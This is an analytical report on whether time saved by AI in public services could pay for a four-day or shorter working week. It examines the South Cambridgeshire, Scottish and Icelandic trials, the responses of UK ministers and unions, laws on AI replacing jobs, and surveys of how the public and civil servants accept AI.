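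This makes the trials useful for a government that does have AI. If Copilot saved the 6% of time that its users reported, an office on 37 hours would have to save another 8% to reach 32, about as much as Scotland's development agency saved without AI. But the two savings may overlap. An AI note-taker saves no time on a meeting that a team has already cancelled, so the combined saving would probably be smaller than their sum.

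### How far to trust the trials

Nearly all the evidence comes from employers who wanted to take part. In South Cambridgeshire, the chief executive had been studying the four-day week for a doctorate since 2020, although councillors made the decision. In Scotland, only two bodies joined. Organisations that volunteer are more likely to have managers who believe in the idea, and to have wasted time that is easy to find. An evaluator quoted in the University of Salford's *Four day week pilot in Scottish public sector shows benefits for wellbeing* says the two Scottish bodies were complex organisations with some scepticism about the policy, and calls them "an excellent stress test". That partly answers the objection, but even sceptical volunteers differ from organisations that refused.

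Neither British trial had a control group, and Pink and colleagues say their analysis cannot prove that the four-day week caused any of the changes. In the University of Salford's *Council votes to permanently adopt four-day week following extensive independent analysis* (2025), Kamerāde defends the work on the grounds that the indicators were objective and the methods "open and replicable". Open methods let others check the calculations, but they can't show what would have happened on a five-day week. A comparison with similar councils over the same months would help, and English councils already report planning times to the government. If planning also sped up in neighbouring districts, much of South Cambridgeshire's improvement would have another cause.

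The wellbeing results are self-reported, and staff had a strong reason to be positive because they could have lost their day off if the results were bad. Large changes like the rise from 4% to 84% are hard to explain by overly positive answers alone, and lower turnover and more job applications also suggest that the improvement was real. The small reported gains in "productivity and focus" are less reliable.

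Staff also don't always work the shorter hours in their contracts. When five Scottish public bodies moved from 37 hours to 35, 79% of those surveyed said they had consistently kept to the new schedule. The others presumably did some unpaid work. One South Cambridgeshire manager described finishing the team's work on a day off (Eichler, 2023, *South Cambs denies tampering with 4-day week trial report*), but later learned to share it out better. If many staff worked unpaid throughout a trial, the measured gain in output per hour would be too high.

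Critics have also questioned the evaluators' independence. The Autonomy Institute, which led the Scottish evaluation and published *Going Public* with an Icelandic campaign group, argues for shorter working hours, though its team in Scotland included academics from several universities. *Council's four-day week trial evidence under scrutiny* (Faragher, 2023) reported on emails that the TaxPayers' Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes, obtained in 2023. The emails showed that researchers at Cambridge's Bennett Institute had let the council suggest changes to a draft. The writer of one email worried that critics would have the analysis "ripped apart". The Bennett Institute said its work was independent, the council had not commissioned it and the changes were minor.

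For the 2024 evaluation, South Cambridgeshire District Council published its correspondence with the researchers, successive drafts and the performance data. Anyone who suspects the researchers of bias can use the data to rerun the regressions. The universities worked for free, according to the council's *Independent analysis of the trial*. The remaining weakness is that the council collected the data itself and, as The Spectator points out, decided when a complaint had been resolved.

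People also tend to work harder when someone is watching them. This is a serious problem in a three-month trial, but 27 months is a long time to keep up extra effort, and most of the improvements lasted. Staff also had an incentive to keep services up, because they knew they could lose the free day if services suffered. The council treats the day off as something staff earn by getting their work done, so that incentive may survive the end of the trial.

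### Desk work and services that need people present

A planning application can wait from Friday to Monday while the officer has a day off, but a care home resident who needs help getting out of bed cannot wait that long. This explains most of the difference between Gothenburg's results and the others.

Office staff can find quicker ways to finish a file, but in a care home, a prison or a hospital ward, much of the output is someone's presence. A ward that needs ten nurses on duty day and night needs 1,680 hours of work a week. Before allowing for leave and sickness, that takes about 45 nurses on a 37-hour week and 52.5 on a 32-hour week. Working faster doesn't reduce the hours of cover needed, so staff numbers have to rise by about 16%. When Iceland later extended shorter hours to shift workers, the extra health staff were expected to cost about 4.2 billion krónur a year.

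Some services fall between these two types. Bin crews have to be on the road, but they can finish sooner on better routes. South Cambridgeshire still met its target for collecting bins on time in almost every month after its crews joined. Jörden and Alayande note that the council was already reviewing the routes because of new housing. The Spectator argues that the council could have used the better routes to employ fewer people, and says that the permanent scheme needed two extra lorries. The council would answer that it was already struggling to recruit drivers.

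Even desk staff have to be reachable. If half of a team of eight takes Mondays off and the other half takes Fridays off, only four people are in on each of those days. A two-person team has one person in, and a lone specialist's work is uncovered on their day off. About half the councillors who spoke to Jörden and Alayande had concerns about reaching officers, and some said it was impossible on Mondays and Fridays. Spreading days off across the whole week would keep four-fifths of a large team at work each day but leave no day when everyone could meet.

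Desk work and staffed services still differ when AI is used. A tool that writes up nurses' notes gives them more time with patients, which improves the service, but a ward that needs ten nurses on duty still needs ten. The hospital has to hire more nurses to shorten their week.

A public body with both kinds of work could use savings from one to pay for the other. Suppose 100 of the example benefits office's 1,000 staff work at public counters that must stay open for the same hours. Moving everyone from 37 hours to 32 would require 16 more counter staff, costing about AU$2 million a year. The office could pay for them by leaving 16 desk posts empty. The remaining 884 desk staff would have to produce 17.7% more per hour, instead of 15.6%, to keep up with the claims.

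## Who can grant or block shorter hours?

Even a benefits office with the money for extra counter staff would need permission to adopt a 32-hour week. Councillors decide for English councils and ministers decide for civil servants, while in Iceland unions and employers settle hours together. Good trial results have changed few British ministers' minds.

### England's ministers and South Cambridgeshire

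English councils employ their own staff, so ministers cannot simply forbid one to shorten its week. But ministers can intervene if they judge that a council is breaching the Best Value Duty, a requirement in the Local Government Act 1999 to keep improving services with regard to economy, efficiency and effectiveness. They can order the council to change course or appoint commissioners to run some of its functions.

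In 2023 Lee Rowley, then the local government minister, cited this duty when he asked South Cambridgeshire to end its trial. Local Government Lawyer's *Councils undertaking four-day working week should "cease immediately"* reports his objections that the council had missed its target for re-letting homes in every month of the trial, and was answering fewer calls and resolving fewer first time. The council continued the trial, and over the first 15 months re-letting did slow, but the council answered a larger share of its calls than before.

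The government then warned every other council in *Four-day working week arrangements in local authorities*, which the Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities published in October 2023. Ministers told councils with a four-day week to "cease immediately" and ruled out even trials. They objected mainly because they did not believe a four-day week gave local taxpayers value for money, and because they thought no council should remove "up to 20%" of its capacity while struggling to improve services. They encouraged councils to solve their recruitment problems and become more efficient in other ways, including with digital tools.

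The 20% figure is too high for South Cambridgeshire, where a full-time week fell by 13.5%. Ministers were measuring capacity in hours, whereas the council was measuring what staff got done. If AI let staff do the same work in 32 hours, the council would lose hours but no output. Ministers could still object that the duty requires services to improve, and a council that uses its whole productivity gain to shorten hours only maintains them.

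The Local Government Association replied that councils know best what works for their communities, according to The MJ, a magazine for council managers. The guidance had no legal force, and ministers accepted in it that councils are independent employers, so they put pressure on South Cambridgeshire by other means. Civil Service World reports that they issued a Best Value Notice, a formal warning that required the council to send in hundreds of pieces of performance data every week, and threatened financial penalties for councils that copied South Cambridgeshire.

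In May 2024 Michael Gove, then the communities secretary, issued statutory guidance, which councils must take into account. He called the four-day week "part-time work for full-time pay" in the foreword, and South Cambridgeshire received a further notice the same day, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Government issues statutory guidance on best value standards and interventions* (2024).

### Labour kept the objection

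The Labour government that took office in July 2024 at first seemed more relaxed. It let the notice lapse that autumn and withdrew the 2023 guidance in November. But it kept Gove's statutory guidance, which lists full-time pay for part-time work "without compelling justification" as a possible sign that a council is failing.

In October 2025, three months after South Cambridgeshire made its shorter week permanent, the government wrote to the council's leader, Bridget Smith, expressing "deep disappointment" at the decline in the council's housing services. In December the communities secretary, Steve Reed, wrote to all English councils to remind them of the government's position on part-time work. *Communities Secretary warns councils not to adopt a four-day working week* (Winson) reports both letters.

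There was a political reason behind the legal one. Catt and Wright, in *English councils warned against adopting four-day week*, quote an unnamed Labour source saying that for voters, "seeing council staff working a four-day week just won't cut it". The source wanted the best possible service five days a week. South Cambridgeshire's offices do open five days a week, but that doesn't fully resolve a worry about appearances, and better performance figures can't resolve it either.

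In The Independent's *Don’t do four-day working weeks regardless of improved performance, Government tells councils*, Smith responds by pointing to the council's savings, lower staff turnover and extra job applications. Smith blames the three housing declines on outside causes such as the cost of living, and complains that the ministry had given no feedback on a recent meeting about the policy. Rising living costs could well have made rent harder to collect, but the trial had no control group, so the figures can't show whether the shorter week caused the declines or the improvements.

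In January 2026 Alison McGovern, a minister in Reed's department, was asked in Parliament whether the government would bring back the 2023 guidance. She replied that the 2024 guidance already set out the policy.

| Date | What ministers did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Told councils to stop four-day weeks and trials | Withdrawn in November 2024 |
| May 2024 | Issued statutory guidance that lists full-time pay for part-time work as a possible sign of failure | In force until the ministry issues a new version |
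| December 2025 | Wrote to all councils to restate the policy | Relies on the 2024 guidance |
| July 2026 | Published a draft to replace the 2024 guidance | Consultation closed on 7 October 2026 |

The draft, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *The Best Value Duty* (2026), uses almost the same wording on part-time work. The ministry explains that it does not treat such signs as a checklist and would intervene only when a council showed serious failings of several kinds. A council should therefore not lose its powers over a shorter week alone. Much depends on what counts as a compelling justification. South Cambridgeshire could cite its difficulty recruiting planners, but a council with few vacancies would have a weaker case.

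The same list of warning signs includes a lack of "transformation to create efficiency savings". A council that used AI to save time and gave all of it to staff could therefore attract criticism for both the shorter week and the lack of savings.

The draft guidance also covers councils that the government is abolishing as it merges small authorities into larger ones. Cambridgeshire is due for reorganisation, and any successor to South Cambridgeshire would inherit staff on a 32-hour week and staff from other councils on 37 hours. It would have to decide which terms to offer everyone.

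### Lambeth considers a trial

Some councils are still interested despite the warnings. In October 2026 Lambeth, a London borough that Reed led from 2006 to 2012, confirmed that it would review whether to try a four-day week. *Lambeth to review potential for four-day week trial* (Lepone, 2026) reports that the council's Green Party leadership hopes for less sickness, higher productivity and lower recruitment costs. The council has committed only to assessing whether a trial is possible and what it could achieve.

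Lambeth would be a harder test than South Cambridgeshire because, as a London borough, it runs social care for adults and children, which a district council does not. Social workers can write up notes faster with AI, but they still have to visit families, and a child at risk can't wait until a social worker returns from a day off.

Andy Burnham had become prime minister by late July 2026, after Reed's letters, according to Civil Service World's *DfE strike ballot fails to hit 50% turnout threshold* (2026). The consultation on the draft guidance continued under his government, which can still change the line on part-time work before it issues the final version.

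### What ministers told civil servants

In the civil service, ministers are the employer and can refuse shorter hours directly. In 2024 John Glen, then a Cabinet Office minister, turned down the PCS union's request for a shorter week on the same pay and called the evidence for it "slim at best", according to Personnel Today's *PCS union announces strike ballot of 160000 civil servants*. His description was fair for central government, where no department had run a trial, but his refusal also meant that departments would not gather that evidence.

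Managers' interest in shorter hours does not guarantee them. Forestry Commission leaders asked the PCS union for evidence that staff wanted a shorter week. In a late 2025 survey, 93% of the union members who answered said they did, though the union would not disclose how many had replied. The Commission then said it had no plans for a four-day week.

One weakness in PCS's wider case was its use of modelling that predicted larger effects than public bodies have seen. The modelling predicted that a shorter week would reduce staff turnover by 57% and absence by 65%, saving the government about £3.6 billion. The Independent gives the same 57% fall in turnover for a 2022 trial at 61 British companies. In South Cambridgeshire, turnover fell by about 40%, and at Scotland's development agency the share of working days lost to sickness rose slightly. Even spread across the whole civil service of roughly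 500,000 people, the predicted saving would be about £7,000 each, compared with the £530 per employee that South Cambridgeshire saved.

### Scotland's 32-hour week and its workforce target

The Scottish government paid for an evaluation of its 32-hour week pilot and published it on 27 August 2025. The two public bodies in the pilot had kept up their services, but the public finance minister, Ivan McKee, immediately ruled out extending the policy. Markson (2025), in *Scottish Government*, reports his statement that the government and its agencies "will not be moving to a 32-hour week" and would instead offer the pilot's more efficient working practices to the rest of the public sector.

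McKee did not dispute the results. The minister praised staff for sharing skills and working more closely together, and noted that the government already supported flexible working and had recently moved to a 35-hour week. But staff had found those practices to earn a day off. If other offices adopt them on a 35-hour week, the time saved will go to more service or fewer staff, and employees will have less reason to look for savings. Ruby Gibson, a PCS national officer in Scotland, replied that the question was no longer whether a shorter week could work but whether the government would "back what works".

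In June 2025 the Scottish Government instead set a target of cutting the number of people in devolved public services by an average of 0.5% a year until 2029–30. The Scottish Fiscal Commission, the country's official forecaster, reports in *The Scottish Government's efficiency and workforce plans* (Burnside, 2026) that the government is counting on efficiency savings of £1.5 billion over three years. About 15% of that, or roughly £225 million, is due to come from the workforce.

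Shorter hours and fewer staff would have to share the same productivity gain. An office that cut its week from 35 hours to 32 would need 9.4% more output per hour to maintain its output. If it also lost 0.5% of its staff every year for five years, it would need 12.2% more. A finance minister could reasonably worry about promising both.

Scotland's public sector workforce grew in 2025–26, the first year of its reduction target, so the government now has to make larger cuts in the remaining years. Higher inflation will also trigger clauses in several pay deals, at an estimated cost of £43 million in 2026–27. These pressures make shorter hours even less attractive, because they would add costs in hospitals and prisons, although the pilot tested only office work.

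### How Iceland spread shorter hours

Iceland's trials ended in binding agreements because unions and public employers had run them together and then had to negotiate new contracts anyway. About nine in ten Icelandic workers belong to a union, so a national contract reaches nearly everyone. Haraldsson and Kellam estimated in *Going Public* that by June 2021 contracts covering 86% of the workforce had shortened hours or given workers the right to shorten them.

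That widely quoted figure is a poor guide to how much shorter the week became. Many private sector contracts cut it by less than an hour. In the public sector, daytime staff with a 40-hour week won a guaranteed cut of 13 minutes a day, or 65 minutes a week, from January 2021. Each workplace could then vote to cut the week to 36 hours if its staff gave up their fixed paid breaks.

The breaks account for most of the reduction. They came to 35 minutes a day, or 2 hours and 55 minutes a week, and the guaranteed 65 minutes brings the total to four hours. A 40-hour week with those breaks contained 37 hours and 5 minutes of work, so staff who worked all of their new 36 hours would need to produce only about 3% more per hour to keep output the same. By that measure, the 6% saving that Copilot users reported would have been more than enough for Iceland's change.

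Hours fell further for shift workers, whose week went from 40 hours to 36 in May 2021, and to as little as 32 on the most demanding rotas. This was the expensive part of the change because wards needed extra staff, though the expected 4.2 billion krónur a year was less than half a percent of government spending. New agreements in 2024 made 36 hours the standard week for many public employees.

Iceland's ministers were one party to a negotiation over shorter hours, and in return employers gained control over how staff used their breaks. Scottish staff had a successful pilot but no contract to make the shorter hours permanent, and their minister could end the matter with a statement.

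### What PCS wants from AI

PCS has tried to connect shorter hours with AI directly. In April 2026 its assistant general secretary, John Moloney, wrote to the Cabinet Office to propose a national agreement on AI and robotics. Global Government Forum's *UK civil service trade union sets out demands for use of AI* (2026) sets out its seven parts:

1. Departments would introduce no AI system without early consultation and union agreement, and would disclose the systems they already use.
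2. AI could not make decisions about staff, monitor them or write reports without human oversight, and could not impersonate a person.
3. Nobody would lose a job or be downgraded because of AI.
4. Before a rollout, unions would receive assessments of its effects on jobs, equality, privacy and safety, as well as plans for retraining and a clause allowing them to pause it.
5. Departments would commit to training staff as their roles change.
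6. Staff would share in productivity gains through higher pay, shorter hours or both, possibly including a four-day week.
7. Unions would take part in regular reviews, and existing agreements could change only with their consent.

A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that AI was already saving time on administration, "freeing up civil servants to boost their impact on what matters most", by which they meant better public services. The government also promised AI training through a new National School of Government and Public Services. The spokesperson did not mention pay, shorter hours or job guarantees, so the government was in effect choosing to expand services.

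The third and sixth demands are hard to combine if staff want their share as pay. Saving time frees no money if every post stays filled, so the finance ministry would have to provide new funding for a pay rise. But an office can use the saved time to shorten hours, so a union that insists on protecting every job has good reason to ask for its share in hours.

A deal could share the time saved between staff and the public. If the example benefits office split its 6% saving equally, the week would fall from 37 hours to about 35.9, and the office would decide 3.2% more claims. Ministers could then show voters that the queue had shortened along with the working week. Both sides would still have to accept a measurement of the time saved, which few departments can provide.

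Kaye, who works for the think tank Re:State, argues that a blanket guarantee against AI job losses would stop the government from realising many of the gains. Kaye says some services may need fewer posts, while others should use the time saved to shorten queues or make better decisions. Kaye cites government modelling that estimates AI could bring £5.2 billion in productivity improvements and £1.1 billion in cost reductions, and concludes that savings on this scale are plausible only with a smaller headcount. That may be true of the cost reductions, but the government could take much of the £5.2 billion as faster or better work by the same staff, so it would not necessarily lose all of that under a job guarantee.

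Kaye does want meaningful consultation and serious commitments to training and redeployment. An agreement that kept staff employed without preserving every post could satisfy much of this argument. Managers could leave posts empty when people retired, and move staff to other work when AI took over theirs. PCS would have to accept a smaller civil service, which it currently opposes.

### The strike ballot of autumn 2026

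In May of that year, the PCS conference passed a motion requiring a ballot by the end of September if employers did not move on its demands, according to *Support the National Campaign on Pay, Jobs and Terms and Conditions* (2026) by PCS Independent Left, a faction within the union. The leadership sent employers letters of dispute with a deadline of 2 October. International Business Times UK's *UK Public and Commercial Services Union Demands Raise, Shorter Work Week* (2026) reported that critics questioned the four-day week's cost and its effect on services.

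The ballot closed on 2 December. Turnout was 50.66%, and 74% of those who voted backed strikes, which is a little over a third of the members entitled to vote. British law requires a turnout of at least 50%, and PCS counted each employer separately. Members at 86 of the 135 employers, including the Department for Work and Pensions and the tax authority, can take action. PCS has called a one-day strike of more than 100,000 members for 17 December, followed by an overtime ban and a refusal to work beyond contracted hours.

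PCS's *Ballot results December 2026* (2026) includes some tiny employers. At the Attorney General's Office, four people could vote and two did, just enough to meet the turnout threshold. A ballot at the Department for Education had missed the threshold in July, and PCS asked Burnham to lower it.

The result gives the union some bargaining power over hours, but it is weak evidence of how much civil servants care about them. PCS is now campaigning on five headline demands: pay, jobs, pensions, terms and conditions, and industrial relations. A member might have voted yes only for the pay rise. If talks begin, the union may well give up progress towards a four-day week in exchange for money, since ministers have offered neither.

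### Deals that shared savings with staff

The British government has shared efficiency savings with civil servants before. Around the end of 2008, the PCS union called off a threatened strike in return for a deal that released money from efficiency savings for pay bargaining in individual departments. The government also said there was no 2% cap on pay rises, according to Personnel Today's *Strike threat averted as government does deal with PCS*. Mark Serwotka, then PCS's general secretary, called the deal an important breakthrough, although the union still had to test it department by department.

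The deal was easier to reach because departments had just cut tens of thousands of posts under the Gershon programme and had money to share, part of it from the salaries of staff who had left. An AI deal that ruled out job losses would start with less money to share. The deal also offered little protection against a change of government. In 2010 the new coalition froze public sector pay for two years for all but the lowest paid.

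There appears to be no signed public sector agreement anywhere that turns time saved by AI into shorter hours. The nearest British precedent is a 2018 agreement between the Communication Workers Union and Royal Mail, the postal company that the government had privatised a few years earlier. They agreed to reduce the full-time week from 39 hours towards 35 by 2022, in stages that depended on productivity improvements such as automated parcel sorting. The week fell by an hour in 2018 and another in 2021, and the reductions then stopped at 37 hours.

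The staged approach would suit AI better than a single jump to four days. Two hours off a 39-hour week is a cut of 5.1%, close to what Copilot users reported saving. Managers could grant each hour only after confirming that services had held up. The risk for staff is that the employer stops when its finances worsen, as Royal Mail did.

### Laws and agreements that limit replacement

Unions have had more success in protecting jobs than in shortening hours. New York State passed the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act in December 2024 and amended it early the next year. The law bars state agencies from using AI in ways that cause employees to be dismissed or displaced, or that transfer their existing duties to an AI system. It also protects employees' rights under union contracts.

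The ban on transferring duties goes further than a promise of no redundancies. Read strictly, it would stop an AI agent from taking over three in ten claims in the example office, even if every employee stayed. An AI assistant that drafts letters for an official to check would be easier to defend, because the official still does the job. The strict reading would protect posts but rule out the largest productivity gains, including those that could make a four-day week possible.

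New York's legislators listed a reduction in ordinary working hours as a form of partial displacement, alongside lower pay and benefits, presumably because hourly staff who work less also earn less. A shorter week on full pay would not reduce earnings, but a state agency that wanted one would need a clear agreement with its unions to avoid a dispute over the clause.

American federal employees would need a new law to get a 32-hour week on full pay, because Congress has set a basic working week of 40 hours for full-time staff. A union contract would not be enough, and in March 2025 President Trump ordered many agencies to stop bargaining with unions, on national security grounds.

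In Germany, a collective agreement for federal employees that took effect in 2022 provides for retraining and pay protection when digitalisation changes or removes someone's job. The employer can still reorganise the work, so the agreement leaves more room for AI than the New York law does. A ministry could also still shrink through retirements.

European unions and government employers reached a broader agreement on digitalisation in central government in October 2022. It covers remote work, the right to disconnect, training, data protection and human control over AI, but does not give staff a share of the time that technology saves. The two sides asked the European Commission to propose making it binding law. The Commission can refuse, as the EU's highest court confirmed in 2021 after the Commission turned down the same request for an earlier agreement on consulting government staff.

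## Does the use made of the gains affect acceptance of AI?

Employees and citizens can resist a government's AI tools even after it wins a dispute with its unions. Employees can avoid the software, or use it and keep quiet about the time it saves. Citizens can phone instead of using a chatbot, appeal against decisions or vote for a party that promises to switch the system off. How the government uses the saved time might affect acceptance in both groups, but perhaps in opposite ways, since a staff cut that lowers taxes may put employees out of work.

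### Public worries about AI and jobs

In a 2026 Ipsos poll for Deloitte's *State of the State*, 37% of people in Britain saw AI in public services as more of a risk and 23% as more of an opportunity, according to Briefly's *Brits fear AI will strip humanity from public services*. Asked to name the top risks, 51% chose less human contact, 50% chose job losses and 47% chose loss of human oversight.

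King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports on an April 2026 survey in which 32% of the public said AI was mainly replacing workers and 24% said it was mainly assisting them. Among employers, 12% said AI was mainly replacing workers and 56% said it was mainly assisting them, yet 22% had already made people redundant or hired less because of AI. Desmarais (2026) reports in *Mass unemployment, civil unrest* that seven in ten people were worried about the economic effects of such job losses.

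These polls show that people worry about job losses, but not whether this worry makes them oppose a particular use of AI in government. Ipsos' *UK public prefers cautious AI integration in public services* comes closer to answering this. In mid-2025, 41% of 3,727 British adults were comfortable with AI handling administrative tasks in the public sector to save costs. Only 32% were comfortable with this if it led to job losses, and 42% were uncomfortable.

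A fall of nine points is too large to be chance in a poll of this size. But in the first question Ipsos described a saving without saying where it would come from, and most savings in office work come from pay. Some of the 41% may not have thought about jobs until Ipsos mentioned them. Ipsos also offered no other use for the time saved, such as quicker decisions or a shorter week.

In the same poll, 60% wanted the government to be cautious about AI, protecting jobs and giving people time to adapt, while 23% preferred rapid adoption. The question combined caution with job protection, so it can't show which one respondents wanted.

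### What people choose when they have to trade things off

In a conjoint experiment, people see pairs of invented options and choose one from each pair. The options' features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the probability that people pick an option.

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, used this method with 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. Each person compared five pairs of AI-assisted systems for deciding work visas and five for parking permits. For half the participants, the parking rules depended on where people lived and gave officials little discretion. For the other half, officials had wide discretion to judge people's needs and caring responsibilities.

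The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the chance that people chose a system, in percentage points.

| Change in the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, wide discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the algorithm's decisions are correct, instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Each application costs £100, instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| People cannot appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
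| Officials make 75% of the decision, instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

The officials' share of the decision is the feature closest to a question about jobs, and it mattered least. In the last column, its effect was indistinguishable from zero. However, people may want an official to check each decision without caring how many officials the office employs.

Cost mattered much more, which seems to favour staff cuts, but the prices in the experiment were at least £40 apart. The example benefits office spends about AU$135 on each claim, so cutting 6% of its staff would save roughly AU$8, or £4, per claim. If small differences in cost affect choices in proportion to large ones, a £4 saving would shift people's choices by about one point at most.

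An office would probably win more support by using the saved time to get decisions right. Raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 90% increased support by four to eight points. Staff who check its work could improve the final decisions by a similar amount, and Robodebt is an example of the harm done by removing those checks.

The experiment has important limits. It took place three years before ChatGPT appeared, and participants had to choose between two systems that both used AI, so they could not reject AI altogether. It also did not vary the speed of decisions, the number of jobs or staff working hours.

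### Trust, control and the reasons governments give

In an experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) asked people in Britain to read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits or bail decisions, in which either people or an AI system did the work. When the description emphasised that AI made the service more efficient, participants trusted government more but felt they had less control.

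Other versions drew attention to the risk that the AI's decisions would be hard to assess, that citizens would have no good way to challenge them, or that the government would become too dependent on the system to go back easily. In these versions, trust and the sense of control both fell sharply.

Dependence on AI is the risk most closely tied to how the saved time is used. If an office cuts the caseworkers whose work an AI agent has taken over, it loses the people who could take that work back. If it keeps them, on shorter hours or working through a backlog, it can still switch the agent off. Staff cuts could therefore lower trust even among people who don't care about civil servants' jobs. Wuttke and colleagues tested dependence in general, so the effect of staff cuts on trust is an inference.

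Job losses may also affect trust in the state more directly. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2025), in *Perceiving AI as labour-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, used large surveys from European countries and found that people lean towards seeing AI as replacing labour, and that those who do tend to be less satisfied with democracy.

The same researchers also ran experiments in which participants read about a future where AI either replaced human labour or created jobs. Those who read about replacement expressed significantly lower trust in democratic institutions, according to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. The scenarios described the whole economy, and a ministry leaving some posts empty is a much smaller change. But people would know whom to blame, because the government itself employs the ministry's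 staff.

The reasons a government gives for using AI can also matter. In a Japanese experiment by Naomi Aoki (2020), people trusted government chatbots slightly more when the government said it was introducing them to give consistent answers and quick replies. *When citizens meet the chatbot* (Alishani and Homburg, 2025) found that people in Estonia who thought a government chatbot useful were more likely to say they would use it. Both results suggest that people respond to benefits they would receive themselves.

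Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, surveyed people in Britain and Japan and found that those who trusted government more were consistently more supportive of AI in administration. Both publics were fairly open to AI in routine work and less so in complex decisions, but opinion was more divided along ideological lines in Britain. An announcement of job cuts might therefore please voters who want a smaller state and put off others, with little change in average support.

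### What civil servants say about AI

Senior British civil servants are more positive about AI than the public. In Otto and Donaghy's survey of 2,067 FDA members, 62% agreed that AI would improve how their department serves the public, and 17% disagreed. Fewer (46%) said that AI would improve their job satisfaction, and 26% disagreed. While 41% wanted their department to adopt AI faster, 34% did not.

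Only 29% of respondents said their employer had consulted them about AI at work, while 66% wanted more say in how their department adopts it. One respondent described consultation meetings held after managers had already made the decision. Among those who explained how they wanted to be involved, 83% offered to help find practical uses and only 3% rejected the government's plans outright.

About two-thirds of respondents had never tried to use AI to improve how their team works. Otto and Donaghy asked them why.

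| Reason for not having tried | Share who gave it |
|---|---|
| Lack of technical skills | 36% |
| Worry about risks to the public | 36% |
| No access to the right technology | 33% |
| No opportunity | 30% |
| No time | 30% |
| Difficult processes, or legal or technical barriers | 25% |
| Not their responsibility | 15% |
| Worry about the effect on their own job | 13% |
| No reward for doing it | 10% |

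Fear for their own jobs ranks near the bottom of respondents' concerns. The 13% who cited it are about 180 people, or 9% of everyone surveyed. Job fears came up more often when respondents described their concerns in their own words. About 300 people, one in seven of the whole sample, mentioned possible harm to the workforce, including lost skills as well as lost jobs.

The 13% is probably too low for the civil service as a whole. FDA members are mostly managers and specialists, and an AI agent is more likely to take over the work of the junior caseworkers who report to them. The fieldwork also ended in September 2025, and staff who have since watched agents complete whole cases may be more worried.

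Otto and Donaghy also asked which of nine changes would make people more likely to introduce AI in their team. Training in using the technology came first, at 75%, followed by clearer rules at 71%. The list did not include a job guarantee, higher pay or shorter hours, so the survey can't show whether any of these would have ranked higher.

### Does fear of job loss keep staff from using AI?

Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public employees in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries in March 2025 for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026). Of those who had never used AI at work, 23% were concerned about job security, compared with 16% of those who had.

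The gap may exist because fear keeps people away from AI, or because using AI reduces their fear. About 74% of the sample had used AI, so the figures imply that roughly 66% of the worried employees had used it, compared with 76% of the rest. Even if fear explained the whole gap, removing it would raise total use by less than two percentage points.

The participants came from a paid online panel and were probably more comfortable with technology than most public employees. The sample is unlikely to include clerks who avoid computers and fear losing their jobs.

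Fear may have more influence on what staff tell their managers. In the EU countries, 65% of respondents used generative AI but only 19% said their organisation had adopted it, so many of them were presumably using tools their employer hadn't provided. One FDA member admitted using personal devices for AI because the official tools weren't good enough. These people had reason to keep quiet about their use of AI because of workplace rules, not job cuts. Neither survey covered whether staff hide the time they save because they expect to lose posts, the behaviour a finance ministry would most like to know about.

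Staff may also hold back if they expect more work in return. In 2023 many of the same researchers found that NHS workers thought AI could save them the equivalent of a day a week, and suggested that this might strengthen the case for a four-day week. After their new survey, they suggested that higher demands may be absorbing the time. About 80% of generative AI users said it made them more productive, and nearly a third said it had raised what was expected of them. But the share reporting higher expectations depends heavily on South Africa, where it was over half. In Britain, the EU and the United States it was below 20%.

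Staff seem to care more about serving clients well than about their own convenience when deciding whether to use AI. *Why Do Civil Servants Delegate Empathic Engagement with Clients* (2025) reports an experiment on what would lead 300 German civil servants to let AI handle the empathic side of their contact with clients. Whether the AI would serve clients well mattered most, while saving time had some effect. However, people may overstate their public spirit in a survey, and the result may not apply to less sensitive tasks, such as drafting a memo.

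Hemesath, Hornung and colleagues (2026) are testing whether municipal officials in Germany and Switzerland reject efficiency gains that come with workforce cuts. Their study, *Strategic Considerations and Self-Interest in Bureaucrats’ Preferences for the use of AI*, should give a more direct answer, but they were still collecting data in the spring of 2026.

### The case for giving staff a visible share

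Otto and Donaghy open their report with an early argument for sharing productivity gains, written by the socialist Annie Besant in 1889. Besant wrote that workers constantly look for better methods when each improvement also improves their own lives, and she saw no reason for this to stop "when the added productivity of labor lightens the task".

On this argument, managers need staff's help if AI is to save more than scattered minutes, because staff know which checks are pointless and which forms nobody reads. Staff who expect their ideas to put a colleague out of work have reason to keep them to themselves. A free day, or even a free afternoon, is a visible reward for sharing them, whereas 26 minutes a day gets used up by other tasks. South Cambridgeshire's staff found many ways to save time when a day off depended on it, and PCS's demand for a share of the gains is based partly on the same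 reasoning.

A shorter week on full pay could also reassure the public, because it would be clear evidence that a government doesn't intend to use AI to replace its staff. It might win back some of the people who become uncomfortable with AI when jobs are at stake.

Besant also says in the same passage that clever workers keep making small inventions even when they gain nothing from them, which is an objection to the case for sharing the gains. The FDA survey fits this. Most of those who hadn't yet tried to introduce AI in their team would like to, and only one in ten of them gave lack of reward as a reason for not trying. Supporters of sharing can answer that a government gets only small inventions without sharing the gains. Nine in ten respondents who had come across AI at work mentioned only basic, personal uses, and redesigning a whole service puts jobs at risk in a way that summarising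 a report doesn't.

Otto and Donaghy prefer to reward civil servants with money rather than time. They propose a "Delivery Dividend", a bonus for those who complete digital projects successfully. The bonus would go to the people who run the projects, but the caseworkers whose saved hours make up the gain would get nothing unless their department also spent its retained savings on them.

### Why voters might object

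Most voters don't work for the government, so a shorter week for officials doesn't directly benefit them. Many are unhappy with public services. In the *State of the State* poll, satisfaction with hospitals and healthcare had fallen from 65% in 2020 to 31%. In the Ipsos poll, the 38% who supported AI in NHS triage, which decides how urgently patients need care, mainly wanted shorter waits. People who want better services may well ask why the time AI saves should go to shorter hours for staff.

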